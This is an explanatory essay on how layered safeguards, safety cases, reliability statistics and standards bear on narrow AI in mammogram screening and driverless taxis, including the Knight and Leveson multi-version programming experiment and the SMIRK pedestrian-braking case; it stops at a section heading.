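# Safety of narrow AI in health care and driving: layered safeguards and the evidence for them

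## Narrow AI in clinics and cars, and the safeguards around it

Weak AI, also called narrow AI, is artificial intelligence built and approved for a limited task, such as marking suspicious areas on a mammogram or driving a taxi within a mapped part of a city. General AI could do most of the intellectual work that people do. The weak AI now in hospitals and cars relies mostly on machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to examples, such as labelled scans or recorded drives, instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. "Weak" refers only to the breadth of the task, and missing a tumour or a pedestrian can still be fatal.

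Learned systems make more mistakes than safety engineers usually accept. *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025) quotes George Pappas, an engineer who chaired a US National Academies committee on the subject. He said that machine-learning researchers may be happy with a system that is right 95 or 97 per cent of the time, while safety-critical systems call for errors of about one in a billion. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a wrong label on an image is seldom a disaster and the stricter figure usually refers to dangerous failures per hour of operation. But the gap is seven orders of magnitude, and it would remain large even after considerable adjustment for these differences. Developers, hospitals and fleet operators therefore use layered safeguards, which are several separate protections arranged so that harm occurs only if all of them fail.

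The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats risk as a combination of how often harm occurs and how severe it is. It calls a system safe when that risk is below the level society tolerates, so a safe system can still carry some risk. Engineers, companies, regulators and the public have to settle that level together, and it differs from one use to the next.

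### Where "narrow" ends

A system is narrow if its makers and regulators have confined it to a particular job, whatever model it contains. General-purpose language models, the technology behind chatbots, are hard to fit into this definition because the same model can summarise a referral letter, suggest a diagnosis and write a poem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, took up the problem in an August 2026 discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). The paper covers devices in which generative methods are integral to the output or the function, and it sets no policy, according to the National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) relays the concern that such a device may accept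 open-ended questions, perform several subtasks and produce variable answers, which makes its intended use hard to confine.

By September 2026 the FDA had authorised no device that uses generative AI or runs on a large language model, according to *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026). Clinics use language models anyway, including 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya where one advises clinicians during consultations. Such an assistant is still weak AI if its operator has confined it to a stated job and someone has approved it for that job. When a doctor pastes a case into a general chatbot, that use falls outside the definition and lacks most of the safeguards.

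### The products and their numbers

AI tools that read images are the largest group in medicine. They search X-rays, scans and photographs of the retina for signs of disease, and some only reorder a radiologist's queue so that urgent cases come first. Risk predictors use records, vital signs or blood tests to flag patients who may be developing sepsis or kidney failure. BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine* describes one from 2025, the TriVerity blood test, which helps emergency departments tell bacterial from viral infection by the activity of the patient's own genes. According to the same article, products are moving from detection through triage and diagnosis towards guidance on treatment.

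Surgical navigation shows surgeons where their instruments are relative to the patient's anatomy. Machine-learning components in this field identify organs, track tools or recognise the phase of an operation. The National Academies note that designers usually keep an expert in charge of the procedure. Clinical assistants, the newest group, draft notes, answer questions and comment on proposed treatments.

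The FDA's list of AI-enabled medical devices had 1,614 entries in its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs, a software vendor. About three quarters of the devices authorised by the end of 2025 were for radiology. The FDA cautions that the list is incomplete. The list also does not include the number of patients each device affects, so it is a poor guide to how widely patients are exposed to these devices.

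On the roads, SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Level 0 the driver does all the driving, though the car may give warnings or brake briefly in an emergency. A Level 1 car steers or controls its speed, and a Level 2 car does both while a human supervises at all times. "Driver assistance" here means Level 2, and Ford's BlueCruise is an example. A Level 3 car drives itself in specified conditions, but a person must sit in the driver's seat ready to take over on request. A Level 4 car does all the driving within its operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions it was designed for) and needs no human fallback. A Level 5 car would drive anywhere in any conditions. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by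 American insurers, points out that no such vehicle exists. The big change for safety comes between Level 2 and Level 3, when the job of watching the road passes from the person to the machine.

The International Energy Agency estimates that about half of new cars in 2025 had Level 2 systems and counts roughly 8,000 driverless taxis in 20 cities worldwide, according to Dnews' *Ο παγκόσμιος στόλος Robotaxi έφτασε περίπου τα 8.000 οχήματα*. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the American market, has about 4,000 vehicles and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Dimauro (2026), in *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*. Its cars had covered 271.3 million rider-only miles (with no human driver in the vehicle) by the end of June 2026 and add about 50 million a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

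Robotaxi counts quickly go out of date and need careful interpretation. *Robotaxi au Texas* (2026), an article on the fan site Tesla Mag, reports that Tesla's entries in the Texas state register rose from 739 on 9 October to 1,302 on 11 November, five more than Waymo's. Registered vehicles may not be in service, and the register does not record whether a safety attendant is on board.

### How learned systems fail

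The best-known weakness is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it meets in use. The National Academies report that models trained on images from one make of MRI scanner lose accuracy on another, and that detectors of pneumonia and retinal disease do worse at hospitals that supplied none of their training data. The same volume describes a drone, trained by trial and error, that beat a Swiss racing champion by half a second. After the organisers changed the course slightly, the human pilots won easily. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early catalogue of accident risks, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) worried most about bad decisions of this kind that produce no error message. The shift can also develop gradually over years as patients, equipment and record-keeping change.

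Rare cases can cause failures even when conditions haven't changed since training. A training set may contain millions of ordinary street scenes but none with an escaped horse. A high average score can hide total failure on such cases. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on Pappas's committee, told Frueh that machine learning researchers have mostly focused on average accuracy, and safety engineers on the worst case.

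More data does not help when a model is trained on the wrong target. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes an American programme that used an algorithm to find patients who needed extra care. Its designers measured need by past spending, and the algorithm systematically underestimated how ill Black patients were. Such a model can predict its target well and still direct help to the wrong people.

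AI systems can also make errors while appearing confident. A language model summarizing a medical record may include a finding that is not in the record, written as fluently as the rest. An image classifier's confidence score can also mislead, since a score of 0.97 does not necessarily mean that the model is right 97 times in 100. These errors are worse than ordinary mistakes for the person using the output, because the usual cue to check it is missing.

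People can also cause failures by misusing these systems. According to IIHS, drivers trust Level 2 systems too much, and the monotony of supervising them wears down their attention. Clinicians are prone to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Some misuse is deliberate. In 2018, researchers put stickers on stop signs that made a vision model misclassify them as speed limit signs.

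Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe five stages by which such faults can lead to harm: a weakness in the data or design, the model's output, the human response to it, a changed decision, and the harm itself. In Kenya's clinics, reviewers found actively harmful advice from the assistant in 115 of 1,469 consultations, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. The figures do not include how many of the 67 harmed anyone. Correct outputs can also lead to bad results. A more sensitive threshold may find more disease, but if it sends more patients to specialists than they can see, everyone waits longer.

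### One mammogram and one taxi ride

The usual model of layered safeguards, from the psychologist James Reason, is a row of Swiss cheese slices. Each slice is a safeguard and each hole a weakness in it, and an accident happens when the holes line up and let a hazard through. The model does not specify whether the holes line up by chance or because one cause has opened holes in several slices at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. How much protection the safeguards give depends heavily on which it is.

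In breast screening with AI, the first safeguard applies before the software runs. The product's authorisation names the patients and imaging equipment it is meant for, and a hospital should not use it on others. The model then marks regions of the images and gives the examination a score. A monitor may reject images that are incomplete or come from an unsupported machine, and the software may abstain on uncertain cases and pass them to a person. Commonly, a radiologist also reads the images and decides whether to call the woman back for further tests. Many European programmes have two radiologists read every case.

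The hospital is the next layer of protection after the radiologist. Sebin and Karaman Sebin propose that it test the product on its own patients before relying on it, track software versions, and monitor whether the clinic can absorb the extra referrals. They acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their scheme prospectively, and that there is limited evidence that this kind of governance reduces harm to patients. The regulator is the last layer. It examines the product before sale, collects reports of malfunctions afterwards, and may oversee a recall, in which the product is corrected or removed.

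Driverless taxis have the same kinds of safeguards, but their order of importance differs. According to Mynet's *Robot Taksiler Nerelerde Yaygın?* (2026), the company sets a service area, maps it to the centimetre and obtains permits for it, and the app rejects addresses outside it. Some operators also exclude motorways or awkward left turns at first. Within the area, learned models identify what the cameras, radar and laser sensors pick up, predict how each object will move, and help to choose a path. Separate checks monitor for broken sensors and high uncertainty. Frueh reports the committee's view that the car should respond to uncertainty by slowing down and gathering more data. If the car cannot continue, it tries to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping, out of traffic where possible.

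Nobody sits at the wheel of a driverless car, so the human safeguard is remote assistance. Remote staff answer queries from the car's software or suggest a way round an obstacle, but they do not drive the car. The operating company maintains the sensors, suspends service in bad weather and issues software updates. In the United States, the federal road safety agency collects crash reports under its Standing General Order and can press for a recall.

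| Safeguard | Mammogram | Driverless trip | A typical hole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on use | Named patients and equipment | Mapped area, permitted roads and weather | Conditions change inside the limits |
| Model | Marks regions, scores the examination | Detects, predicts, plans a path | Rare case, wrong target |
| Monitor or abstention | Rejects unsuitable images, passes on uncertain cases | Slows down, asks for help, stops | Confident error raises no alarm |
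| Human | Radiologist reads and decides | Remote staff answer when the car asks | Automation bias; the car never asks |
| Organisation | Local tests, version records, audit | Maintenance, fleet monitoring, updates | Nobody owns the problem |
| Regulator | Authorisation, malfunction reports, recall | Permits, crash reports, recall | Reports lack detail or a count of use |

The two chains of safeguards differ most in the human check. In the common screening arrangement, a radiologist sees every case, including those where the software is confidently wrong. A car's remote assistant may see only the moments the car flags as difficult, so a confident error at speed can get past both the monitor and the human. Time explains much of the difference. A doubtful mammogram can wait until tomorrow with little harm, but a car has only a second or two to respond. If it abstains by stopping, it may block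 an ambulance or be hit from behind.

### Kinds of evidence

In both medicine and driving, people have collected the evidence that was easiest to get. Hospitals can randomise patients but seldom do so to test these products. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the cleared devices to registered prospective trials. Driving has no such trials, but crashes can be counted and, in principle, miles can too. According to IIHS, only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, so every other American fleet lacks a crash rate. Eight kinds of evidence bear on the safeguards, and each suits a different question.

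- Theory: how much should several imperfect safeguards reduce risk, and under what assumptions?
- Design arguments: has the developer identified the hazards and given a reason to think each one is under control?
- Tests on recorded data and in simulation: how often is the model wrong on cases whose answer is known?
- Experiments on people: do radiologists or drivers notice when the system errs?
- Patient trials: do patients fare better or worse when clinicians use the product?
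- Crash statistics: does a fleet crash more or less often per mile than human drivers on comparable roads?
- Incident reports: what kinds of failure occur in ordinary use?
- Investigations: which safeguards failed in a particular accident, and why did they fail together?

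## Theory: how much protection several imperfect safeguards give

Suppose three safeguards stand between a hazard and a patient, and each misses 1 hazard in 10. Suppose also that their failures are independent, meaning that knowing one safeguard has failed does not change the odds that the others will fail. Then out of 1,000 hazards, 100 get past the first safeguard, 10 of those get past the second, and 1 gets past the third. The probability that all three fail is the product of their separate probabilities, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001. This calculation is attractive for learned systems that are wrong several times in a hundred, because mediocre safeguards seem to provide very good protection when combined.

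Multiplying the safeguards' error rates together assumes that they fail independently. The probability that two safeguards both fail always equals the probability that the first fails multiplied by the probability that the second fails *when the first has already failed*. That second probability can be anything from 0 to 1. If three safeguards that each miss 1 in 10 hazards all miss the same ones, the second and third add nothing and 1 in 10 gets through. If they all miss different hazards, nothing gets through. The error rates are the same in both cases, so they are not enough on their own to calculate the combined protection.

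### Shared causes and hard cases

Reliability engineers often handle common-cause failure with the beta-factor model. It assumes that a share β of each safeguard's failures comes from causes that disable all the safeguards at once, while the rest strike each safeguard separately. If each of two safeguards fails with probability Q, both fail with probability

βQ + ((1 − β)Q)²

If Q = 0.01 and β = 0.1, a tenth of failures are shared. The first term is then 0.001 and the second is 0.009², or 0.000081. The total is about 0.00108, about eleven times the 0.0001 that independence would give, and nearly all of it comes from shared failures. Adding a third safeguard of the same quality lowers the total only to 0.00100. Halving β to 0.05 lowers it to 0.00059 without any new safeguard.

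In a car, the shared cause might be a dirty camera that feeds both the driving software and the monitor that checks it. In a hospital, it might be a new make of scanner that causes errors in both the detector and the program that checks image quality. The model is crude because it leaves out causes that disable only two of three safeguards. It is also hard to estimate β, because joint failures are rare.

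Safeguards can also fail together without sharing any component. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) explains that this can happen because some inputs are harder than others. When one program fails on an input, that is evidence that the input is difficult, so a second program is more likely to fail on it too.

In a made-up example, two radiologists read the same scans without conferring. Each misses 5 per cent of the easier cancers, which make up nine-tenths of the total, and 55 per cent of the rest, which lie in dense tissue. Each therefore misses 10 per cent overall, but both miss the same cancer in 3.25 per cent of cases, instead of the 1 per cent expected if their misses were unrelated. In general, the probability that two such readers both miss a cancer is the square of their average miss rate plus the variance of that rate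 from case to case, so for a given average, a second reader adds less when difficulty varies more.

The table extends both examples to more safeguards, each of which misses 1,000 hazards in 10,000 when it works alone.

| Safeguards | Missed by all if independent | Missed by all if a tenth of failures are shared | Missed by all if a tenth of cases are hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
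| 2 | 100 | 181 | 325 |
| 3 | 10 | 107 | 168 |
| 4 | 1 | 101 | 92 |

A safeguard that tends to fail in different cases than the existing ones therefore adds more protection than another of the same kind. For example, a laser sensor supplies its own light, so darkness affects it much less than it affects a camera.

### Reviewers who see only what the software flags

Protection also depends on which cases reach each safeguard. Suppose software flags 900 of 1,000 cancers, and a radiologist recognises nine in ten of the cancers she looks at. If she reads every examination, the clinic recalls a woman whenever either the software or the radiologist is suspicious, and their errors are independent, the clinic misses 10 cancers. If she reads only the flagged examinations, 100 cancers never reach her and she misses 90 of the other 900, so the clinic misses 190. Even with a perfect radiologist, it would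 still miss 100. In general, if software flags a share s of cancers and a reviewer who sees only flagged cases confirms a share r of those cancers, the clinic finds a share s × r, which cannot exceed s.

Such a reviewer still protects women from needless recalls, because a healthy woman is recalled only if both the software and the reviewer wrongly flag her. The same person can therefore be a good safeguard against one kind of error and none against another. Letting either the reviewer or the software recall a woman increases needless recalls. If each wrongly flags 5 per cent of healthy women, independently, the clinic recalls nearly 10 per cent of them. Even a radiologist who reads every scan may rely too much on the software's marks (automation bias), and then her errors are no longer independent of the software's.

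### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, several teams each write a program from the same specification, and a majority vote among the programs decides the output. The method dates from 1978, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*.

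Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen. All worked from the same specification of a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The experimenters told the students not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. The experimenters then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a separate, heavily tested reference program.

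Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time, including six that never failed. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently, this would have happened on about 126 inputs (a figure that follows from the test statistic in the paper). On two inputs, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared faults were ordinary mistakes. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles as if this were equivalent to comparing the angles, which causes errors in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is 180 degrees, as well as when it is zero. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and in the preliminary analysis every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities.

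Voting still reduced the failure rate by a factor of about 17. Knight and Leveson report in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that a single program failed on an average of 7 inputs in 10,000, while a vote among three failed on 4 in 100,000. If the 27 programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, voting would have reduced the failure rate by a factor of more than 600.

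The *Reply*, nearly five years after the experiment, answered criticism from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and three of his former students. They objected that classroom programmers following a casual process had not really done N-version programming, and that 200 acceptance cases were far too few for critical software. UCLA's own experiment used six programs in six languages, and only one pair of the 82 faults that its teams removed before acceptance was identical.

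Knight and Leveson answered that a voter compares outputs, and that two different mistakes can make the same output wrong. The UCLA team had counted identical faults but published no failure rates, so it had not tested independence. Its specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. Meanwhile, a NASA-led group that included John Kelly, one of the critics, had collected the same type of data on 20 programs from four universities and also rejected independence.

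The critics were right that the programs were small, averaging only about 550 lines, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the problem they set. The critics also claimed that a stricter process would have removed the dependence, but that needed to be measured, and the NASA result suggested otherwise. Littlewood and Strigini, who took no part in the dispute, interpreted the experiments as showing that diversity makes software more reliable, though by much less than if the versions failed independently.

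Learned models have more in common than those students did. Two cancer detectors may have trained on the same public archive, with labels from the same radiologists, and both may lose accuracy when a hospital changes its scanners. Language models have also made it easy to produce many versions of a program, though versions from the same model have, in effect, a single author. The Shape of Code reports that people have started to experiment with the method again.

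A hospital that buys a second detector from another company therefore shouldn't assume that the two detectors' errors are independent. These models err often enough for the hospital to check. Suppose it runs both detectors on 1,000 confirmed cancers and each misses 100. If their errors were independent, they would miss about 10 of the same cancers. If they instead miss 40 of the same cancers, the second detector misses 40 per cent of what the first one missed, and the hospital should use that figure instead of 10 per cent.

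### What running without failure can prove

Counting stops working when failures are very rare. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that surgeons use the rule of three. After n operations without a complication, where n is above 30, the true risk may still be as high as 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. If the risk is p, the chance of n operations without a complication is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 operations without a complication, a surgeon can therefore rule out a risk above 1 in 100, but cannot rule out smaller risks.

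The rule ignores prior knowledge. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, prefer a Bayesian calculation, which starts from a stated prior belief and updates it with the data. They warn that deliberately cautious figures can be counterproductive when used in a later calculation. Such calculations are likely with layered safeguards. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* makes the related point that combining several such limits gives a result more cautious than the intended 5 per cent level.

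In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their reliability. They used a human benchmark of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, according to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

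In 2016 no fleet could do this in reasonable time. Waymo's driverless cars had come close to the distance by the end of June 2026, but one death would end the death-free run, and miles driven on old software are weaker evidence about new software. Showing that a fleet is *better* than human drivers takes much longer. If its true death rate were 20 per cent lower than theirs, it would take about 5 billion miles to distinguish the difference from chance. Over that distance, one would expect about 54 deaths with human drivers and 43 with the fleet. Less severe events are more common, with 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles in the same benchmark, so researchers can compare injury rates long before they can compare death rates.

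For systems that run continuously, Littlewood and Strigini express the limit as a length of time: an observer who knows only that a system has run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t. More generally, the probability that it runs for a further u hours without failure is t/(t + u). An observer would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds of a billion more.

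A good record with earlier products adds little confidence in a new one. If a development method has met its target n times out of n, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes that is 11 in 12, which would be a poor basis for claiming that a product fails only once in a billion hours.

Testing each safeguard to a modest level and multiplying the failure rates would get round the problem only if the safeguards failed independently. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) illustrates this with three programs that vote, each with a one-in-a-million chance, p, of being wrong on any run. If they fail independently, the chance that at least two are wrong on the same run is about 3p², or 3 in a trillion. At one run per second, the risk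 over an hour is then about 1 in 100 million. Without independence, the risk over an hour could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

Measuring how much the programs' failures depend on each other takes as long as testing the whole system. The vote fails whenever any two programs fail together, so the system fails at least as often as the pair that most often fails together. Anyone who claims one failure in a billion hours must show that every pair fails together less often than that.

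In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A century of testing is only about 876,000 hours, so the testers would most likely see no joint failure. If they concluded that the programs fail independently, they would estimate 3 system failures in 10 billion hours, which is too low by a factor of more than 300. Experiments can never confirm independence in extremely reliable systems, although they can refute it in unreliable ones, as Knight and Leveson's did.

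The test time needed depends on how often a system receives inputs. For a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing over ten hours, Butler and Finelli calculate an expected test time of 1.14 million years if it handles ten inputs a second and each test takes a tenth of a second. If it handles one input a day, with the same time per test, the expected test time falls to 1.32 years. A car's software resembles the fast system, and a program that reads mammograms is much closer to the slow one, because a developer can replay years of stored scans in days. Replaying scans is useful only if somebody knows the right answer for each one. It also tests the model alone, without the radiologist or the clinic.

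Aviation reaches its safety levels by also drawing on knowledge of the design. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) consider a team that has examined a system thoroughly enough to be 95 per cent confident that it has no faults. After n hours without failure, the team can expect another 10n failure-free hours, while an observer who knew nothing about the design could only give even odds on another n. An operator can therefore start with a small fleet and use each year without failures to justify the next. The safety engineer Philip Koopman has criticised this practice where it rests only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree with him that early users bear more risk, but consider this acceptable if the prior confidence is sound.

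They think machine learning is too opaque to allow such confidence. They propose trusting the learned part as little as possible and guarding it with simpler components that engineers can fully analyse. This is difficult in driving, because a runtime monitor that is supposed to prevent collisions must detect other vehicles, which usually requires learned perception of its own. The monitor and the system it guards can then fail from a common cause again.

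### Reason, Perrow and Leveson

A calculation of joint failure covers only the hazards and safeguards that someone has listed. According to *Safety of Human–Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), James Reason's Swiss cheese model distinguishes active failures, which show at once in a particular action, from latent failures, which lie dormant in the organisation. The holes in its slices also open and close over time. In the paper's example, a delivery company allows its drivers too little time (the latent failure), so they break the speed limit (the active failure). A latent failure like this can act as a common cause, because the same shortage of time could make a driver speed, skip a vehicle check and ignore a warning.

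The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that adding safeguards would always help. He called certain disasters "normal accidents" because he thought that complex, tightly connected systems would sooner or later produce combinations of events that nobody had foreseen. Each new safeguard adds parts and connections, which make new combinations possible. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a fire-suppression system, which reduces the danger of fire but introduces new hazards if it fails. Knight and Leveson note that redundancy can lower a system's reliability because it increases the number of components.

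Whether a safeguard does more good than harm depends partly on how often it acts when it shouldn't. For example, if a driverless car would hit something once in a million miles, an emergency-stop monitor that prevents nine in ten of those collisions saves 0.9 collisions per million miles. But if the monitor also stops the car needlessly once every 10,000 miles, and one in 50 of those stops leads to a rear-end collision, it causes 2 collisions per million miles. The new collisions may be milder, so the monitor could still be worth having, but its detection rate doesn't account for the collisions it causes.

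Engineers answer Perrow by keeping the added part simple and separate. Knight and Leveson describe two older systems that did this. The Airbus A310 ran two programs for its slats and flaps and disconnected the system if they disagreed for too long, since the crew could land safely without it. Swedish railways ran two programs for signalling and turned the signals red when the results differed. Neither system had to determine which program was right, but both needed a safe state to fall back on, and a car in fast traffic often has none. Comparing two programs also fails to catch a mistake that both make, because their results will agree.

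Nancy Leveson, who worked on the 1986 experiment, came to believe that accidents result from inadequate control rather than from holes in successive safeguards lining up. In her account, a controller, which may be a person, a program or an institution, lacks the feedback or authority to keep the system within safe limits. This can happen even when every component works as specified. Bloomfield and Rushby write that unforeseen interactions of this kind contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes and the loss of Air France flight 447. Leveson's method of hazard analysis, System Theoretic Process Analysis, therefore covers the people and organisations around the machine as well as the machine itself. Bloomfield and Rushby report that Jatho and colleagues applied it to a machine-learning system for monitoring drug prescriptions and found previously unrecognised hazards.

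Reason's slices already include the organisation, and his latent failures cover many of the management faults that Leveson has in mind. The objection still has force, because a row of slices does not represent the effect of one safeguard on another. For example, if a clinic makes its software more sensitive, the radiologist has more flagged scans to read, and may spend less time on each and miss more. The miss rates that the clinic had measured for the software and the radiologist would then both be out of date, even though neither had broken down. Leveson's analysis would direct attention to that link, but the clinic would still have to measure the miss rates again with the software and the radiologist working together.

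## Design arguments: safety cases and built-in safeguards

Testing alone cannot show that a system almost never fails, so developers also point to how they built it as evidence of safety. A safety case is a written argument of this kind, with its supporting evidence. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) ties a safety case to a specific use in a specific operating environment. A case for a self-driving taxi in a dry, sunny city therefore does not cover the same taxi in snow.

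A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A claim might be that a car brakes for pedestrians on country roads, and the evidence might be a test in which it braked 990 times out of 1,000. The argument must give reasons why the test supports the claim. These might be that the test covered the right roads and weather, and that ten failures in 1,000 are few enough because a second safeguard catches most of them. A reader who disagrees can point to the step they think is wrong.

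AMLAS, which Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York, is a method for building the part of a safety case that covers a machine-learning component. It starts from the safety requirements that engineers have already written for the whole vehicle or device. The finished case explicitly assumes that those requirements are correct, so any error in them carries over into the case. The method has six stages, and developers return to an earlier stage whenever a later one reveals a problem.

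### A pedestrian detector in six stages

In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to SMIRK, an emergency brake that exists only in a driving simulator. They published the software, the data and the whole safety argument, and warned that nobody should put SMIRK in a real car.

**Stage 1 (scope).** SMIRK's radar looks for objects that the car will hit in less than four seconds. When it finds one, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then tests whether the image resembles the training data, and a few simple rules reject impossible findings, such as a pedestrian in mid-air. The car brakes only if the detection passes all these checks, and then it brakes at full force. The operational design domain is deliberately limited to a single-lane country road on a clear day, with a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, and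 at most one pedestrian.

A workshop identified two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the result may well be fatal, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something that is not a pedestrian ("ghost braking"), the result can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The ratings of these hazards assume that someone is at the wheel. In a driverless car, nobody could brake for a pedestrian the system missed, so the team would have to redo the analysis from this point.

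**Stage 2: requirements.** The requirement for the whole system is that it brakes if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Nobody can test a neural network against that sentence directly, so Borg and colleagues translated it into numbers, including these:

- The network must detect at least 93 per cent of pedestrians within 80 metres.
- It must miss no more than 7 per cent within 50 metres.
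- It may make no more than one false detection per 1,000 images.
- In 99 per cent of sequences of five images, it may miss the pedestrian at most once.

The camera takes ten images a second, or about 40 in the four seconds before impact, so a single miss does little harm. A run of misses is much more dangerous, and the rule about sequences is meant to limit them. The team took the 93 per cent figure from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance, then checked that it suited SMIRK.

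**Stage 3 covers data.** The images had to show pedestrians from 10 to 100 metres away, from every angle, and at every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. The team generated 4,928 scenes with eight human figures and 100 scenes with cones, cubes and similar shapes. It divided the scenes into sets for training, the developers' own tests and independent verification. The child figure appeared only in the verification set. Hawkins and colleagues cite DeepMind's model for predicting kidney failure as an example of what goes wrong without such planning, because 93.6 per cent of its training data came from male patients.

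**Stage 4: training.** In the developers' own tests, the trained network missed 191 of 135,139 pedestrians. But it missed 169, or more than one in five, in the 778 images that showed only part of the pedestrian. The overall result still met the requirement easily because such images were rare in the test set. Partial views would be common on a road with hedges and parked vans, though SMIRK's design domain excludes both.

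**Stage 5: verification.** On the verification set, the network alone made 330 false detections in 158,066 images within 80 metres, about twice the permitted rate. The anomaly detector cut these to 23, but it also rejected many real pedestrians, so misses within 50 metres rose eighteenfold, from 165 to 2,972 out of 92,592 images. The resulting miss rate of 3.2 per cent was still below the 7 per cent limit.

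SMIRK missed the pedestrian more than once in 2.3 per cent of sequences. Borg and colleagues count this as a pass because the limit in their results table is 3 per cent, but the limit in the requirement they had written down is 1 per cent.

In stage 6, deployment, the team put the network back into the complete system and designed 38 simulated scenes: 25 in which the car must brake for a pedestrian and 13 in which it must not brake for an object. It then randomly varied the numbers in the scenes by up to 10 per cent, so that SMIRK could not pass just by handling the exact original scenes.

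AMLAS requires 34 documents for a system that performs one function on an empty road. The safety case supports a claim about eight human figures in one simulator. Both the training and verification images came from that simulator, so good results on the verification images are weak evidence of how the system would perform with real cameras and people.

### What the standards add

Most software safety standards predate the widespread use of machine learning in vehicles. In *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) name two ways machine learning differs from conventional software that matter for certification: it is statistical, and it depends on data. An inspector can check a conventional braking program by reading it line by line, but cannot check a neural network that way.

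ISO 26262, the main standard for electronics and software in road vehicles, deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming error. It defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk and requires a safety case. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) points out that the standard implicitly treats a system as safe if it carries out its design perfectly. Under this approach, a detector that works as designed but fails to recognise a crouching child has not malfunctioned. The standard also does not require developers to add up the risk from all hazards.

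ISO 21448 addresses that gap by covering hazards that arise when nothing malfunctions but the intended function is inadequate, for instance because the cameras perform poorly in low sun. Developers test the dangerous situations they know about, then search for ones they don't, and change the design until the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but excludes deliberate attacks, such as putting stickers on a stop sign.

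UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, requires a safety case for the whole autonomous product, including its maintenance and operation, and that case cannot rely on a driver to step in. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. It extends the two other ISO standards to errors that come from data and training, and overlaps with much of AMLAS. None of the four standards sets a failure rate at which a learned driving system counts as safe enough. According to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* (2025), the UN and European approval rules use human driving as the baseline instead.

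Waymo also aims for the absence of unreasonable risk. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes a review before each release, followed by monitoring to check whether the cars meet the measures used to approve it. In 2023 the company published an outline of its safety case, which sorts hazards by whether they come from the vehicle's equipment, its driving behaviour or the running of the service. Waymo intends to revise the case as the software and service area change. The outline explains how Waymo builds the argument, but the company has not published most of the evidence.

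### When a simple controller takes over

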